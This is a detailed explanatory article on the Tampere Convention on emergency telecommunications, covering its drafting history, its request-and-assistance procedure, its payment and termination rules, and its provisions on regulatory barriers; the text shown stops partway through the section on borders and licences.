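# The Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications: its rules, its record, and what that record suggests for AI incidents

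## Why relief workers' radios were stopped at borders

The Tampere Convention is a treaty meant to get radios, satellite terminals and their operators into disaster areas quickly, even where import and licensing rules would otherwise delay them. Its full title gives its subject as "the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation and Relief Operations". Governments adopted the treaty in June 1998 at a conference in Tampere, Finland, and it entered into force on 8 January 2005. It binds about fifty states. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator (ERC) is the treaty's operational coordinator and passes on requests for help, with technical support from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and radio spectrum.

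### Why relief teams carry their own radios

Ordinary telephone networks often stop working in a disaster. *Disaster Communications* (Wood, 1996), a manual for small aid agencies, lists the usual causes: cables break, exchanges lose mains power, and more people try to call at once than the network can handle. Mobile phones were hardly more reliable, because they depended on the same trunk lines and on masts near the disaster zone. After the Kobe earthquake in Japan in January 1995, communications breakdowns delayed relief for days and left tens of thousands of homeless people outdoors in freezing weather, according to researchers at New York University.

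A network that survives a disaster may still fail when its backup power runs out. *The Impact of the Regulatory Environment of Telecommunications on Connectivity and Information*, a paper by Hans Zimmermann from about 2003, describes the avalanches that buried part of the Austrian village of Galtür in 1999. The mobile network was mostly intact, but it had lost mains power, and the batteries in the relay stations ran out within hours. The village's only link with the outside was then a single analogue radio channel of the Austrian gendarmerie. Zimmermann was the official responsible for the treaty at the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), the ERC's staff.

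A foreign team therefore cannot count on the local network. It brings handheld radios so that its members can talk to each other and to the on-site coordination centre, and a satellite terminal or long-range shortwave set to reach home. JustGiving's *About The Disaster Relief Communications Foundation*, the fundraising profile of a British charity that provides such equipment, claims that amateur radio was the only effective link with the outside world after the 1988 Armenian earthquake. An ITU recommendation on moving radio equipment across borders treats importing it as the usual course wherever the local network is damaged, overloaded or missing.

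### At the customs desk

Before 1998, a relief team arriving with transmitters could need an import permit, type approval (an official finding that a model of radio meets national technical standards), a licence to transmit, and a certificate for the operator. The host country did not necessarily recognise licences from the team's own country.

The fullest account of such a case is the ITU's *Is This a Radio?*, a feature for World Telecommunication Day 1997. A search-and-rescue team landed in central Asia within hours of an earthquake. Immigration officers issued visas on the spot. A health official wanted to quarantine the rescue dogs but gave way after the team explained their work and showed the dogs' vaccination certificates. Then a customs inspector noticed the walkie-talkie on the team leader's belt. The leader had licence documents for every set, but the inspector said they were not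 valid in his country. The team would need type approval for each radio, then permits from the Ministry of Telecommunications. The ministry was in the badly damaged town centre, and its staff were quite possibly under the rubble the team had come to search. The team left the airport without part of its equipment. Some members had hidden radios under their overalls, and the satellite terminal got through because it was in an unmarked box.

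The ITU says this case is real and by no means unique, but it names no country or year and describes the delay only as "a lot of precious time". The feature was also advocacy. It ended by showing how the same scene might look under the coming treaty and appealing to national telecommunications authorities to support the treaty. ITU training material describes the same pattern, also without dates or places, and adds that officials have confiscated equipment, including that of international humanitarian organisations, and have arrested operators.

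The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), which studied all kinds of legal obstacles to foreign relief, provides better evidence that the problem was general. Its *IDRL Results of Field Studies* (2003) listed delays over visas, the import of relief goods and equipment, and the use of telecommunications among the main bureaucratic obstacles. Such delays are therefore well documented, but their usual length is not. The days lost at Kobe cannot be used to estimate it, because they were caused by broken networks rather than customs officers.

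Relief organisations still depended on the host government after their equipment had cleared the airport. Zimmermann's clearest example comes from Afghanistan in 2001, after the treaty's adoption. Relief organisations set up a temporary mobile telephone network there with three base stations, mainly for UN staff. They also gave phones to Afghan institutions, which made sense operationally but made the network look like a public telephone service and weakened its claim to special treatment as relief equipment. The authorities ordered it dismantled before the national networks were working again, and relief workers' communications got worse.

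Aid agencies learned to work around the rules. CARE's *Procurement, import and regulations*, undated guidance for its staff, recommends buying equipment locally where possible and warns that customs duties on satellite equipment can be extremely high. It adds that it is often easier for staff to carry a set in by hand for personal use than to import it formally. This may work for a satellite phone but hardly for a base station, and it leaves the carrier exposed if an official later asks for a licence. The ITU's feature quotes a seismologist who, while inspecting instruments in the mountains, hid his walkie-talkie because the police would have taken him for a rebel and the rebels would have taken him for a policeman.

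### Why governments kept control

Governments had reasons for these rules. Customs services tax trade, keep out threats to health and look for contraband, and the IFRC's *International Standards on Customs and Disaster Relief* accepts that some of these concerns remain legitimate after a major disaster. Radios can also interfere with each other when they transmit on the same frequency. Michael Goddard, then director of spectrum policy at the UK Radiocommunications Agency, wrote in his foreword to Wood's manual that relief communications had to work without threatening other legitimate users. Many governments also saw control over telecommunications as essential to their sovereignty, and a government facing an insurgency had an obvious reason to want to know who held a transmitter.

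In most cases, according to the IFRC, the receiving government grants at least a partial waiver for relief goods. But a waiver granted after the earthquake requires an official who has the authority to grant it and whom the team can reach, and the team in the ITU's story had no such official.

Governments had dealt with emergency communications at sea long before. Zimmermann traced the priority of emergency messages back to the Paris telegraph convention of 1865. From 1906 radiotelegraph stations had to give absolute priority to distress calls, and after the *Titanic* sank in 1912 larger ships had to carry radio and keep a continuous watch. The Radio Regulations, the binding international rules on the use of radio frequencies, set emergency frequencies for ships and later for aircraft. On land, the regulations left priority communications to each national authority, because the drafters had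 not expected land-based radios to cross borders. The preamble to the 1998 Tampere Convention refers to more than fifty international instruments that gave absolute priority to life-saving messages, but that priority does not help a team whose transmitter is held at customs.

International bodies had tried to close the gap with recommendations. In 1970 the Customs Co-operation Council, the forerunner of the World Customs Organization, asked governments to waive import restrictions on relief consignments and to clear them outside normal hours. The IFRC's *International regulation of telecommunications in disaster relief* describes similar efforts on radio. In 1977 the International Conference of the Red Cross recommended that governments authorise relief workers in advance to use all available telephone and radio facilities, and the UN Economic and Social Council adopted the same text. In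 1979 a world radio conference urged governments to assign the Red Cross specific frequencies for disaster work. None of these recommendations obliged a customs inspector to let a radio through, so the Tampere Declaration of 1991, a statement by experts, called for a treaty.

### The relief coordinator and the ITU

The ERC's post was new in 1991. Its predecessor, the Disaster Relief Coordinator, dated from 1971 and headed the UN Disaster Relief Organization, which had a strong mandate but little money and few staff. *Coordination to Save Lives* (Steets, Meier and colleagues, 2012), a history of UN humanitarian coordination, describes how the organisation failed in early 1991, when large numbers of Kurds were trapped inside Iraq at the end of the Gulf War. Its mandate to help people displaced within their own country was unclear, and the UN turned instead to its refugee agency, too late to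 prevent a high death toll.

On 19 December 1991 the General Assembly adopted resolution 46/182, which turned the old post into that of Emergency Relief Coordinator. It did so without a vote (UN General Assembly, 1992), but the negotiations had been difficult. Some governments feared that the resolution would legitimise foreign intervention disguised as humanitarian aid, and the agreed principles include respect for the sovereignty, territorial integrity and national unity of states. The same fear lay behind the licensing of radios.

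The ERC coordinates the UN's humanitarian assistance, acts as the contact for governments and non-governmental organisations, and chairs a standing committee of UN agencies, non-governmental organisations and the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The first ERC, the Swedish diplomat Jan Eliasson, headed a small Department of Humanitarian Affairs from April 1992. A UN reform that began in 1997 moved some of the department's operational tasks elsewhere and turned it into OCHA. According to Steets and colleagues, member states wanted a coordinator without relief programmes of its own because this created fewer conflicts of interest. OCHA organises funding appeals, circulates information and brings the agencies together, but it does not command them or the government of the affected country.

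Zimmermann describes how coordination of this sort improved radio licensing. In several operations, relief agencies had applied to the national regulator separately. The regulator resented the duplicate requests and assigned the agencies different frequencies, so some staff could not properly reach the radio room that monitored their safety day and night. The agencies' joint working group on telecommunications then agreed that one officer should represent all of them. In Syria in 2003, during the Iraq crisis, this approach produced a framework agreement that Zimmermann called very favourable. It needed the Syrian government's consent, but nobody had to give an order.

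The ITU is older and more technical. Its members are states, and its work falls into three sectors: radiocommunication, technical standards and telecommunication development. The ITU says all three contribute to emergency communications, for example by setting international rules for emergency radio services and harmonising laws on moving equipment across borders. Through the Radio Regulations, ITU members divide the radio spectrum into bands and allocate each band to a type of use, such as maritime or land mobile radio. Each state then decides who may transmit on which frequency within its territory and issues the licences. The ITU can recommend that a government admit a rescue team's radios and can help the two sides find a usable frequency, but it cannot license the radios itself.

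### How a state becomes bound by a treaty

Anything stronger than a recommendation needed the consent of each state, and consent to a treaty usually comes in stages. A conference first adopts the text, but adoption binds no state. A government may then sign the treaty, which makes the state a signatory and normally signals an intention to join. To become a state party, bound by the treaty's terms, the state must usually also ratify it. This means that the government completes whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and formally confirms its consent. Some states call this step acceptance or approval. A state that never signed can join in one step, by accession. The Tampere Convention also allows definitive signature, by which a government declares that its signature alone binds it.

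The difference matters in practice. Around 2003, by Zimmermann's count, more than 60 states had signed the Convention but only 24 had become parties.

Each state sends its documents to the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official records. The Tampere Convention's depositary is the UN Secretary-General, and the Treaty Section of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs does the work. A treaty with many members enters into force, or begins to bind the states that have joined, once a set number of states have consented. A state that joins after that becomes bound on its own later date. When joining, a state may also make a reservation, a formal statement that it excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself, as far as the treaty permits.

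For radios to get through customs, a government that ratifies the Convention also needs to amend its national regulations to waive radio licences in a disaster, a step that lies outside treaty law. In the happy ending the ITU imagined, a future customs inspector checks his file and finds that his government has done both. Airport inspectors apply the national rules they have been given, so if those rules haven't changed, they can still hold the radios even though their country is a party to the treaty.

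The resulting treaty is a framework for sending telecommunications help from one country to another. Removing regulatory barriers had been the main aim since 1990, according to the ITU's *The Tampere Convention*. The host government keeps the right to supervise the help it receives. The Convention does not set up a hotline between governments or a system for warning the public.

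## From expert declaration to treaty, 1991 to 1998

The first international conference on disaster communications met in Geneva in 1990. Relief and telecommunications experts did most of the early work on the treaty and wrote a fairly strict draft. Governments took up the draft late and weakened several of its duties before adopting it in June 1998.

No official commentary explaining these changes had appeared by 2007. The fullest account is the ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), which the organisers of a later conference in Tampere commissioned as a background paper. It covers only some of the articles, but it quotes drafts and governments' proposed amendments. The UN's Treaty Section reviewed the first edition in 2006, but not the explanations of why the drafters avoided armed conflict and radio frequencies, which were added in the second edition.

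### The experts' call

The UN General Assembly had proclaimed the 1990s a decade for reducing natural disasters, and the Geneva conference considered what telecommunications could contribute. In May 1991, the ITU's Secretary-General reported in *The Safety of Human Life* (Tarjanne, 1991) that the ITU and other organisations had proposed a project to speed telecommunications equipment through customs after a disaster, and that the project could eventually lead to an international convention.

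Experts met in Tampere the same month. The ITU's keynote address there, *IIC Conference on Disaster Communications* (1991), is dated 20 May. The participants came from humanitarian organisations, national regulators and private companies, and they could not commit their governments to anything. The Annenberg Washington Program, an American communications policy institute, published their statement as *The Tampere declaration on disaster communications* (Conference on Disaster Communications, 1991).

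The Declaration called for a convention that would limit or remove regulatory barriers, including national rules on the temporary assignment of radio frequencies. It also called for an inventory of resources. The UN's Disaster Relief Coordinator was to lead the drafting in cooperation with the ITU and other bodies. At the same time, the experts accepted that national authorities had primary responsibility for managing disasters and communications.

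According to the ITU's *Second Tampere Conference on Disaster Communications*, the experts also wanted an intergovernmental conference by 1993 to prepare the negotiations, but governments did not meet that date. The ITU's *Report on Implementation of Resolution 7 of WTDC-94* (1998) acknowledges that the subject seemed to have been dormant since 1991. One possible reason is that the UN replaced the office of the Disaster Relief Coordinator only months after the Declaration had asked that office to take charge.

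The ITU revived the idea in 1994. Its development conference in Buenos Aires asked the Secretary-General to work closely with the UN Department of Humanitarian Affairs, OCHA's predecessor. Later that year in Kyoto, the ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, endorsed the Declaration and told the ITU Council to take account of the need for a convention.

### The Working Group's draft

The Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications, an open forum convened by the UN, drafted the Convention. Its members included UN agencies, large non-governmental organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the ITU, along with experts from companies and universities. Zimmermann, who ran its secretariat, described it as a steering committee for the users of emergency telecommunications. The ITU's list of members does not include national governments, which would have to carry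 out the treaty. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (2014), the committee of relief bodies that the ERC chairs, counts the Convention among the working group's main achievements.

An April 1996 draft by the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (1996) already had most of the treaty's final structure. The annotated text cites a third draft, from May 1996, in which the article on regulatory barriers has the same number. Readers can see how much changed in two years by comparing the April draft with ICET-98's *Tampere Convention* (1998), the conference's own edition of the treaty.

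| Subject | Draft of April 1996 | Text adopted in June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | An operational and a technical coordinator, neither yet chosen | The ERC, with technical support from the ITU |
| Entry into force | Consent of six states, a number still in brackets | Consent of thirty states |
| Application before entry into force | A state may declare that it applies the treaty provisionally | No such article |
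| Inventory | Each state must keep a current list of available resources | Each state must name an authority able to identify resources; details are optional |
| Action plan | Each state must try to draw one up | A state may submit its plans if it wishes |
| Regulatory barriers | States must reduce or remove them where possible | The same duty, but only in conformity with national law |
| Reservations | Allowed on a few listed provisions | Allowed without a stated limit |
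| Review conference | A majority of the parties can call one | No such clause |

Governments also made two provisions subject to national law: the duty to let equipment and staff pass through their territory, and the immunities of relief personnel. But they strengthened the draft too, by adding the recognition of foreign type approvals and operating licences to the list of ways to reduce barriers. The lack of such recognition was the problem the rescue team faced in the ITU's airport story.

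*Love Thy Neighbor* (Rahrig, 2010), a law journal article, describes the treaty as a flexible framework that does not demand compliance. That description fits the treaty's article on regulatory barriers better than the treaty as a whole, since each party must, for instance, tell the coordinator which of its authorities may request and offer help. Fred Cate, a law professor who advised the conference chairman, listed three contributions of the treaty: "the force of multinational moral persuasion", a structure for handling requests, and a way to find and develop good practices and model agreements.

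Governments showed signs of caution before the conference. In a 1997 message the ITU's Secretary-General said that the Council had approved the convention in 1996 and that he expected a conference to adopt it later in 1997, but the conference did not take place until June 1998. In late 1997 a world radio conference urged governments to give "their full support" to the convention's adoption and national implementation. By March 1998 Canada and several Caribbean states were proposing a weaker appeal at a development conference in Valletta, Malta. Their draft resolution, the ITU's *Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation and Relief Operations* (1998), urged governments only to consider giving full support. Judging by the Convention's preamble, the resolution the Valletta conference adopted was weaker still, asking governments to keep examining the text with a view to considering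 such support.

### One coordinator instead of two

The 1996 draft divided the administrative work between two coordinators. The operational coordinator would pass on requests for help, while the technical coordinator would keep the inventories, the action plans, the list of national contact points, and the list of steps each state had taken to reduce regulatory barriers. The ITU was the natural candidate for technical coordinator because it already dealt with the ministries and regulators that held most of this information.

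According to the ITU's annotated text, the drafters abandoned the idea of making the ITU technical coordinator because the ITU did not support it. But in its report of 5 March 1998, the ITU told governments that it might take on this role and would then have to develop and maintain several databases. If both documents are right, the ITU turned against the role, or made its opposition known, in the last fifteen weeks before adoption. The annotated text does not give the ITU's reasons.

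Governments gave the whole job to the ERC and told it to seek the ITU's cooperation, especially on the inventory and regulatory barriers. This made a humanitarian office with no regular role in radio licensing responsible for the records. The ITU Secretary-General and the ERC exchanged letters on cooperation in 1998. Later that year, the ITU's member states told the Secretary-General to work out practical arrangements with the ERC (ITU News, 1998).

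The conference named a post in the treaty rather than a department, so that the UN could assign the role to another official without amending the text. The Under-Secretary-General who then held the post attended and accepted the task. During the consultations, experts had added a sentence limiting the coordinator to coordination "of an international nature", to protect each state's control over relief work on its own territory.

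### Disasters rather than humanitarian crises

The drafters chose the word "disasters" over "humanitarian crises", which would have covered wars as well as earthquakes. Relief workers need radios in both, but according to the ITU's annotated text, the drafters feared that extending the treaty to situations that might involve armed conflict would endanger its adoption. Some early drafts covered only natural disasters.

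The Convention's definition of a disaster is broader than this history suggests. It covers any serious disruption of society that puts people's lives or health, their property or the environment at significant and widespread risk. The cause can be natural, accidental or human, and the disruption can come suddenly or build up over a long time. The Working Group's draft of April 1996 had almost the same wording. The definition does not mention armed conflict, so a government could cite the wording to argue that a war qualifies, or the drafting history to argue that it does not. Zimmermann evidently took a wide view, since he described the temporary telephone network in Afghanistan in 2001 as having privileges under the Convention, which was not yet in force.

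Governments also considered how long an emergency lasts. At informal consultations in Geneva on 27 and 28 April 1998, and again in Tampere, delegates pointed out that no international standard existed, and they set no time limits. The treaty covers measures to predict and prepare for disasters, so states can use it before one happens.

### No frequencies in the treaty

None of the drafts reserved radio frequencies for relief teams in every country, although this could have avoided much of the licensing problem and all the drafts treated spectrum rules as a possible barrier. According to the ITU's annotated text, this was because specific provisions would have conflicted with the Radio Regulations and because national authorities assigned the frequencies that relief teams commonly used. Most states would therefore have found such a treaty very hard to accept. The drafters also left out technical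 standards, partly because they expected technology to change quickly in ways they could not fully predict.

Relief agencies also tried to get common frequencies by another route. In May 1997 the Working Group agreed on a proposal for specific narrow-band frequencies for coordination between agencies and for staff safety, and revised it in June 1999. The group tried to take the proposal through the ITU's procedures but failed. In 2003 a world radio conference encouraged governments to consider certain bands for public protection and disaster relief in their national planning, but did not require them to.

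### Inventories and action plans

An inventory seems like the easiest part of such a treaty to agree on, since it requires states to share information rather than change their customs or radio law. The experts had asked for one in 1991, and the 1996 draft required every state to keep a current list of the people, equipment and other resources it could make available, and to send a copy to the technical coordinator. The draft also required each state to try to prepare a plan for sending those resources abroad once it had accepted a request.

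The United Kingdom doubted that governments or the international coordinators would have the resources to maintain all this, and asked for something simpler. Its comment refers to the inventory and the action plan as Articles 9 and 10, their numbers in the 1996 draft, so both duties had apparently survived until shortly before the conference. Other delegations objected on legal grounds, because in some countries companies and charities owned the equipment and the government had no power to make them disclose it.

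Under the adopted article, a state must name the authority that can identify such resources, but it can choose whether to send details of them. Relief organisations may submit information on the same terms. The ITU's *A Life-Saving Treaty*, a short account on the union's website, still says that the Convention requires states to make an inventory and develop an action plan, but this describes the 1996 draft, not the treaty. The British concern about resources proved justified, as the coordinator's office had not completed the inventory by 2007.

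### The conference of June 1998

Finland, which had also hosted the experts in 1991, invited governments to Tampere for 16 to 18 June 1998. There they agreed that the treaty would take effect once thirty states had joined. This was a compromise between delegations that wanted it in force as soon as possible and others that wanted to wait for at least half the members of the UN or the ITU, so that it would apply widely from the start.

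The UN had 185 members in 1998, so requiring half of them to join would have meant 93 states, and with about fifty parties, the Convention would still not be in force. With the Working Group's figure of six, it would have taken effect by early 2001. The compromise figure delayed it until January 2005, and without the draft's article on provisional application, states had no ready-made way to apply it sooner.

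Sources disagree slightly on attendance. According to the annotated text, 76 states attended, 16 of them as observers, along with 15 observer organisations. The ITU's website says that the delegates of 75 countries adopted the treaty unanimously. That figure must include most of the observer states, because only 60 states took part in full. The difference may be a counting error, but 76 is the preferable figure because only it comes with a breakdown. Observers do not normally take part in adopting a treaty, so "unanimously" probably means without opposition among the 60.

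Thirty-three states signed on 18 June, the day of adoption, but none became a party that year because each still had to ratify. The treaty was open for further signatures at UN headquarters in New York from 22 June 1998 until 21 June 2003. Only states could join, which later caused difficulties for the European Community.

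## How a request for help travels under the treaty

Under the Tampere Convention, help begins when a government asks for it. Article 4 sets out how a state party makes a request and how other states answer. Other articles define the main terms, set the coordinator's tasks, and cover contact lists, payment and the end of assistance. A state that receives a request must answer it, but no state has to ask for help, give it or accept it.

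### Which events and which kinds of help count

Article 1's definition of a disaster includes human causes and slow processes, so it can cover a chemical leak caused by human error or a drought that develops over several years. Trillard (2007), the French Senate's rapporteur on whether France should join, thought in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* that the definition could also cover a large terrorist attack, a tsunami or a large-scale pandemic.

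The disruption must still be serious and the threat widespread, which excludes smaller events. If a ship's anchor breaks an island's submarine cable, the loss of internet access may disrupt society badly but would hardly pose a widespread threat to life unless hospitals or storm warnings depended on the cable. No institution is responsible for deciding borderline cases. The government that wants help first judges whether its situation qualifies, and a government that disagrees can decline to help.

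Because the treaty also covers "disaster mitigation", which includes prediction and monitoring, a government could request radio links for sensors on a volcano that may erupt, or satellite phones two days before a cyclone is due. The April 1996 draft by the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications covered prediction and preparation but not monitoring, which the negotiators added later. They also removed the words "early warning" from Article 3, which now describes equipment that provides "information" about hazards. The rewording probably had little legal effect, because both versions only gave examples of what cooperation might include.

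"Telecommunication assistance" is also defined broadly. It means providing telecommunication resources, or anything else intended to help people use them. Telecommunication resources include staff, equipment, information, training, radio spectrum and network capacity. A satellite operator that donates capacity from abroad is therefore providing assistance, even though no goods cross the border. Fuel for the generator at a mobile phone mast probably counts too.

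It is harder to say whether the Convention covers satellite images. Zhao, a law professor in Hong Kong, argued in *Disaster Management and the Tampere Convention* that they are not telecommunication resources themselves but can reasonably count as support, because they help people use equipment in a particular place. This is convincing for an image that a technician uses to choose a site for an antenna, but less so for a flood map that an aid agency uses to plan food deliveries, since the map would be just as useful to someone without a radio. Whether the Convention covers an image may affect what it costs. Zhao notes that the Convention allows helpers to charge, while members of the Disaster Charter, an arrangement for sharing satellite data, do not pay each other.

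### Asking and answering

Article 4 can be set out as five steps:

1. A state party asks another state party for help, either directly or through the operational coordinator. It must specify the scope and type of help it needs, and what it has done about immunities and regulatory barriers.
2. The coordinator must immediately pass on any request it receives to "all other appropriate States Parties". A state that has asked another state directly must tell the coordinator as soon as possible.
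3. Each state that receives the request must promptly decide whether to help and tell the requesting state. If it offers help, it must also state the scope, conditions and any cost.
4. A state that decides to help must inform the coordinator as soon as possible.
5. The requesting state accepts the offer or rejects all or part of it.

The Convention does not define "appropriate", so the coordinator can presumably leave out a state that obviously cannot help, such as a neighbour hit by the same cyclone. Every state that receives the request must reply, even if only to decline. It need not give reasons, and Article 4 contains no penalty for failing to reply.

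The 1996 draft did not require states to tell the coordinator about direct requests or decisions to help. The final treaty requires both, so the coordinator should hear of every request and every promise of help. It may not hear of refusals, because a state that declines only has to tell the state that asked. The draft also did not require the requesting state to describe its measures on immunities and regulatory barriers. That information should help a government judge, before it sends equipment, whether customs officers are likely to hold it.

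Article 3 requires states parties to cooperate, but it does not oblige any of them to supply a network. A signatory that has not ratified the treaty has no duty even to cooperate. The Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a guide for relief organisations, claims that signatories must ensure "the installation and operation of reliable, flexible telecommunication resources" for relief workers, but those words come from Article 3's list of what cooperation may include.

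### Why companies cannot ask and states need not report

Only a state party can make a request under the Convention, so companies, charities, Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies and UN agencies cannot. Zhao points out that a local Red Cross or Red Crescent organisation must ask the state to make the request for it. A telephone company whose network has collapsed can still hire equipment from abroad in the ordinary way, but only its government can start the treaty procedure.

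However, these organisations can offer help, and a requesting state may approach them directly. Article 4 recognises their right to provide assistance under the laws that apply to them, so a satellite company may still need an export licence from its own government. The duty to reply promptly applies only to states, so a company can ignore a request.

This difference probably exists because a request creates duties for the country receiving the help. Its government must, for example, protect foreign staff and equipment and see that the equipment goes back afterwards. A company cannot commit its government to these duties. Article 4 also makes assistance depend on the consent of the party that requested it, so if a company could make requests, foreign teams might arrive with the company's consent rather than the government's.

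The Convention does not require a state to tell others that a disaster has happened. A state has to report only what it has done under the treaty, such as asking for help, deciding to give it, ending it or changing its rules on equipment. Article 3 mentions sharing information about disasters, but only as an example of cooperation. A government that loses its networks and wants no foreign help can therefore stay silent without breaking the Convention, although it may have reporting duties under other agreements.

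This fits the treaty's purpose, which was to speed up help that a government had decided to accept. The request gives potential helpers the information they need. The arrangement is much less useful to a neighbouring country that wants to know about a danger before the affected government asks for help.

### Who pays

Article 7 allows a state to make its help conditional on payment. The two states must then put the terms in writing before the help begins, including the amount or how it will be calculated, and any other conditions, such as the currency. They can refer to a published price list. The requesting state owes nothing until it has agreed to the terms. Once billed, it must pay promptly and let the money leave the country freely.

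A state that sends equipment without written terms has no claim to payment under the Convention. Trillard and the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de Tampere* (2012), a Luxembourg government bill, both state that the requesting state must set out in writing what it will have to pay. Under Article 7, however, the written terms are a matter for both states, and the assisting state proposes them, so the requesting state does not have to draw up a list of charges during an emergency.

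A state can charge the full price for its assistance, but when deciding whether to charge and how much, it must consider factors that include UN humanitarian principles, the impact of the disaster, the affected country's capacity to respond and the needs of developing countries.

Zhao suggests that helpers expect to be paid for telecommunication assistance, but Article 7 only permits them to charge. Glavany's (2007) report to the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, described how the ITU supplied satellite phones and terminals after disasters and covered all the costs, including transport and use. Zhao also advises governments to reach preliminary agreements on costs with telecommunications companies before they join the Convention, which seems sensible whether or not helpers usually charge.

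The same payment rules can protect a company or relief organisation, but only if the requesting state has consented to its help and that company or organisation has told the state it will follow Articles 4, 5 and 7. If another agreement between them conflicts with these rules, that agreement takes priority.

### How the help ends

Either state can end the assistance at any time by giving written notice. The two states must then consult about how to wind it up, bearing in mind the risk to human life and to relief work still under way. Under the 1996 draft, a state could only request termination, and only after consultation.

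Either the recipient state or the helper can end assistance, although the IFRC's fact sheet on the treaty, *Regulation of Emergency Telecommunications* (2005), describes recipient states as having full control over when it starts and ends. A country that relies on borrowed satellite terminals therefore has no guarantee that it can keep them until its own network is working again.

One clause of Article 6 refers to a state "requesting termination", apparently left over from the draft. That state must notify the coordinator, who must help end the assistance if asked. The Convention still binds both states afterwards, so a government cannot avoid paying agreed costs or keep borrowed equipment by ending the arrangement.

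### The lists of authorities and resources

For this procedure to work, the coordinator needs to know who can speak for each government. Under Article 8, each state names an authority that may request, offer, accept and terminate assistance. The state must try to tell the coordinator promptly about any change to this authority or to the one that identifies resources.

Companies and relief organisations may tell the coordinator how they authorise offers of help and how they end that help. The article does not mention procedures for requesting help, which is consistent with the rule that these bodies cannot request it.

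The coordinator must circulate the lists of authorities to states parties, other states and appropriate organisations, unless whoever supplied the information has restricted its distribution in writing. An out-of-date contact could cause hours of delay, since a foreign government may want to check that a request comes from an official with the power to make it.

The UN already had a similar task outside the treaty. In 1991 the General Assembly asked it to keep a central register of specialists, supplies and equipment available at short notice, and OCHA set up the Central Register of Disaster Management Capacities. According to the ITU's annotated text, experts later proposed dropping the inventory of telecommunications resources and keeping only the contacts for the Convention, which OCHA could perhaps add to its register at little extra cost. The proposal would have kept the part of Article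 8 that is essential to a request for help.

### What the coordinator and the ITU can do

The Convention gives the operational coordinator these tasks:

- pass on requests for assistance immediately;
- keep and circulate the lists of national authorities;
- publish an up-to-date list of the measures states have taken to reduce regulatory barriers;
- draw up a model agreement on payment;
- help to wind up assistance when a state asks;
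- use its best efforts to prepare other model agreements, share good practice and inform states about the treaty.

The coordinator cannot order a state to send help or even to answer a request. It has no right to inspect a damaged network or to check a government's account of a disaster. It coordinates only between countries, and the host government supervises assistance on its own territory. Glavany therefore overstates the coordinator's role when he says that relief organisations work under its supervision.

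UN relief coordinators may be working in the affected country, but their authority to be there comes from the ERC's wider humanitarian mandate and the government's agreement rather than from the Convention.

The ITU supports the coordinator but does not relay requests. The coordinator must seek the ITU's technical support under Article 2 and consult it when preparing model agreements and information systems. The ITU is not a party to the treaty, and its help must be consistent with its own purposes. On its website, the ITU says it assists when the coordinator requests it.

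The ITU can still supply equipment. Because it is an intergovernmental organisation, a requesting state can ask it directly for satellite phones of the kind Glavany described.

### A cyclone cuts an island's cable

Suppose a cyclone breaks the only submarine cable to an island state that is party to the Convention. The mobile network still works in the capital but has no link abroad, and the outer islands have lost all contact. The government needs 40 satellite terminals and six technicians. All the countries it approaches are also parties. The times in the table below are invented, but the last two columns follow the treaty.

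| Time | What happens | Time limit | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The cyclone cuts the cable. | None, because the island need not report it | Not applicable |
| Hour 5 | The island's communications ministry sends a request to the coordinator. | None | The island can choose not to ask |
| Hour 6 | OCHA staff pass the request to other states parties. | "Immediately" | Nobody: the coordinator must pass it on |
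| Hour 14 | Country A offers 25 terminals free of charge. | "Promptly" | Country A |
| Hour 16 | Country B offers 15 terminals for a fee, with six military technicians. | "Promptly" | Country B |
| Hour 17 | Country C declines to help. | "Promptly" | Country C, as it does here |
| Hour 20 | The island accepts the terminals but rejects the technicians. | None | The island |
| Hour 22 | The island and Country B agree the cost in writing. | Before the help begins | Either state |
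| Hour 45 | The terminals arrive. | None for delivery | Either state can still end the help |
| Day 32 | With the cable repaired, the island gives written notice that it is ending the help. | At any time | Nobody: the notice needs no consent |

The Convention provides no dedicated line to the coordinator, so the ministry needs a working satellite phone or shortwave radio to send its first message. It could also have asked for the terminals before the storm, when the cable was still working.

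Country A bears its own costs because its offer set no payment terms. Country B charges a published rate of $60 a day for each terminal, so 15 terminals used for 30 days cost the island $27,000. The written terms need to state the rate but not the total. If Country B had sent the terminals first and mentioned the cost a week later, the island would have owed it nothing under the Convention.

At hour 5, the island can also ask a satellite company for extra capacity without going through the coordinator. The company may refuse or ignore the request. If it agrees and wants the protection of Article 7, it must tell the island that it will follow the relevant articles.

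The treaty sets no deadline in hours for any of these steps. If Country C had taken four days to reply, the island could have argued that this was not prompt, but the treaty's dispute procedure would hardly have helped, because it allows six months for consultation before the two states can ask an outsider to help settle the dispute. The Convention does set fixed periods for other matters, such as 180 days for responding to a proposed amendment and 90 days for a withdrawal to take effect.

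The ITU's annotated text does not explain why replies have no deadline. The 1996 draft also used only "immediately" and "promptly", so governments did not remove a stricter limit from that text. States that want a deadline, such as six hours, can agree on one among themselves, because Article 3 allows additional agreements. In its impact study, annexed to Trillard's report, the French government expected permanent agreements of this kind to settle the difficulties in advance and make very rapid help possible.

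## What states promised about borders, licences and immunity

After a government accepts an offer of satellite terminals, it still has to let them through customs. Article 9 of the Tampere Convention requires every state party to reduce regulatory barriers, and Article 5 sets out what a requesting state owes the foreign people and organisations that come to help. Both articles leave most of the detail, and much of the decision, to national law.

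### Reducing the barriers

Under Article 9, states parties "shall" lower these barriers or do away with them, but only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law". The article counts delays as barriers too, so a government that has a waiver on paper but takes a week to sign it still has something to fix. It gives six examples of what a state can do, shown here with invented illustrations:

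- **Revise the rules:** parliament abolishes import permits for satellite phones.
- **Exempt certain equipment during relief work:** rescue teams' handheld radios need no licence until the operation ends.
- **Clear equipment in advance:** a charity registers its terminals with customs before the cyclone season.
- **Recognise foreign approvals and licences:** the regulator accepts a Canadian type approval instead of testing the radio again.
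- **Speed up the review:** an official decides on a licence within hours.
- **Waive the rules temporarily:** a minister suspends licensing for 30 days.

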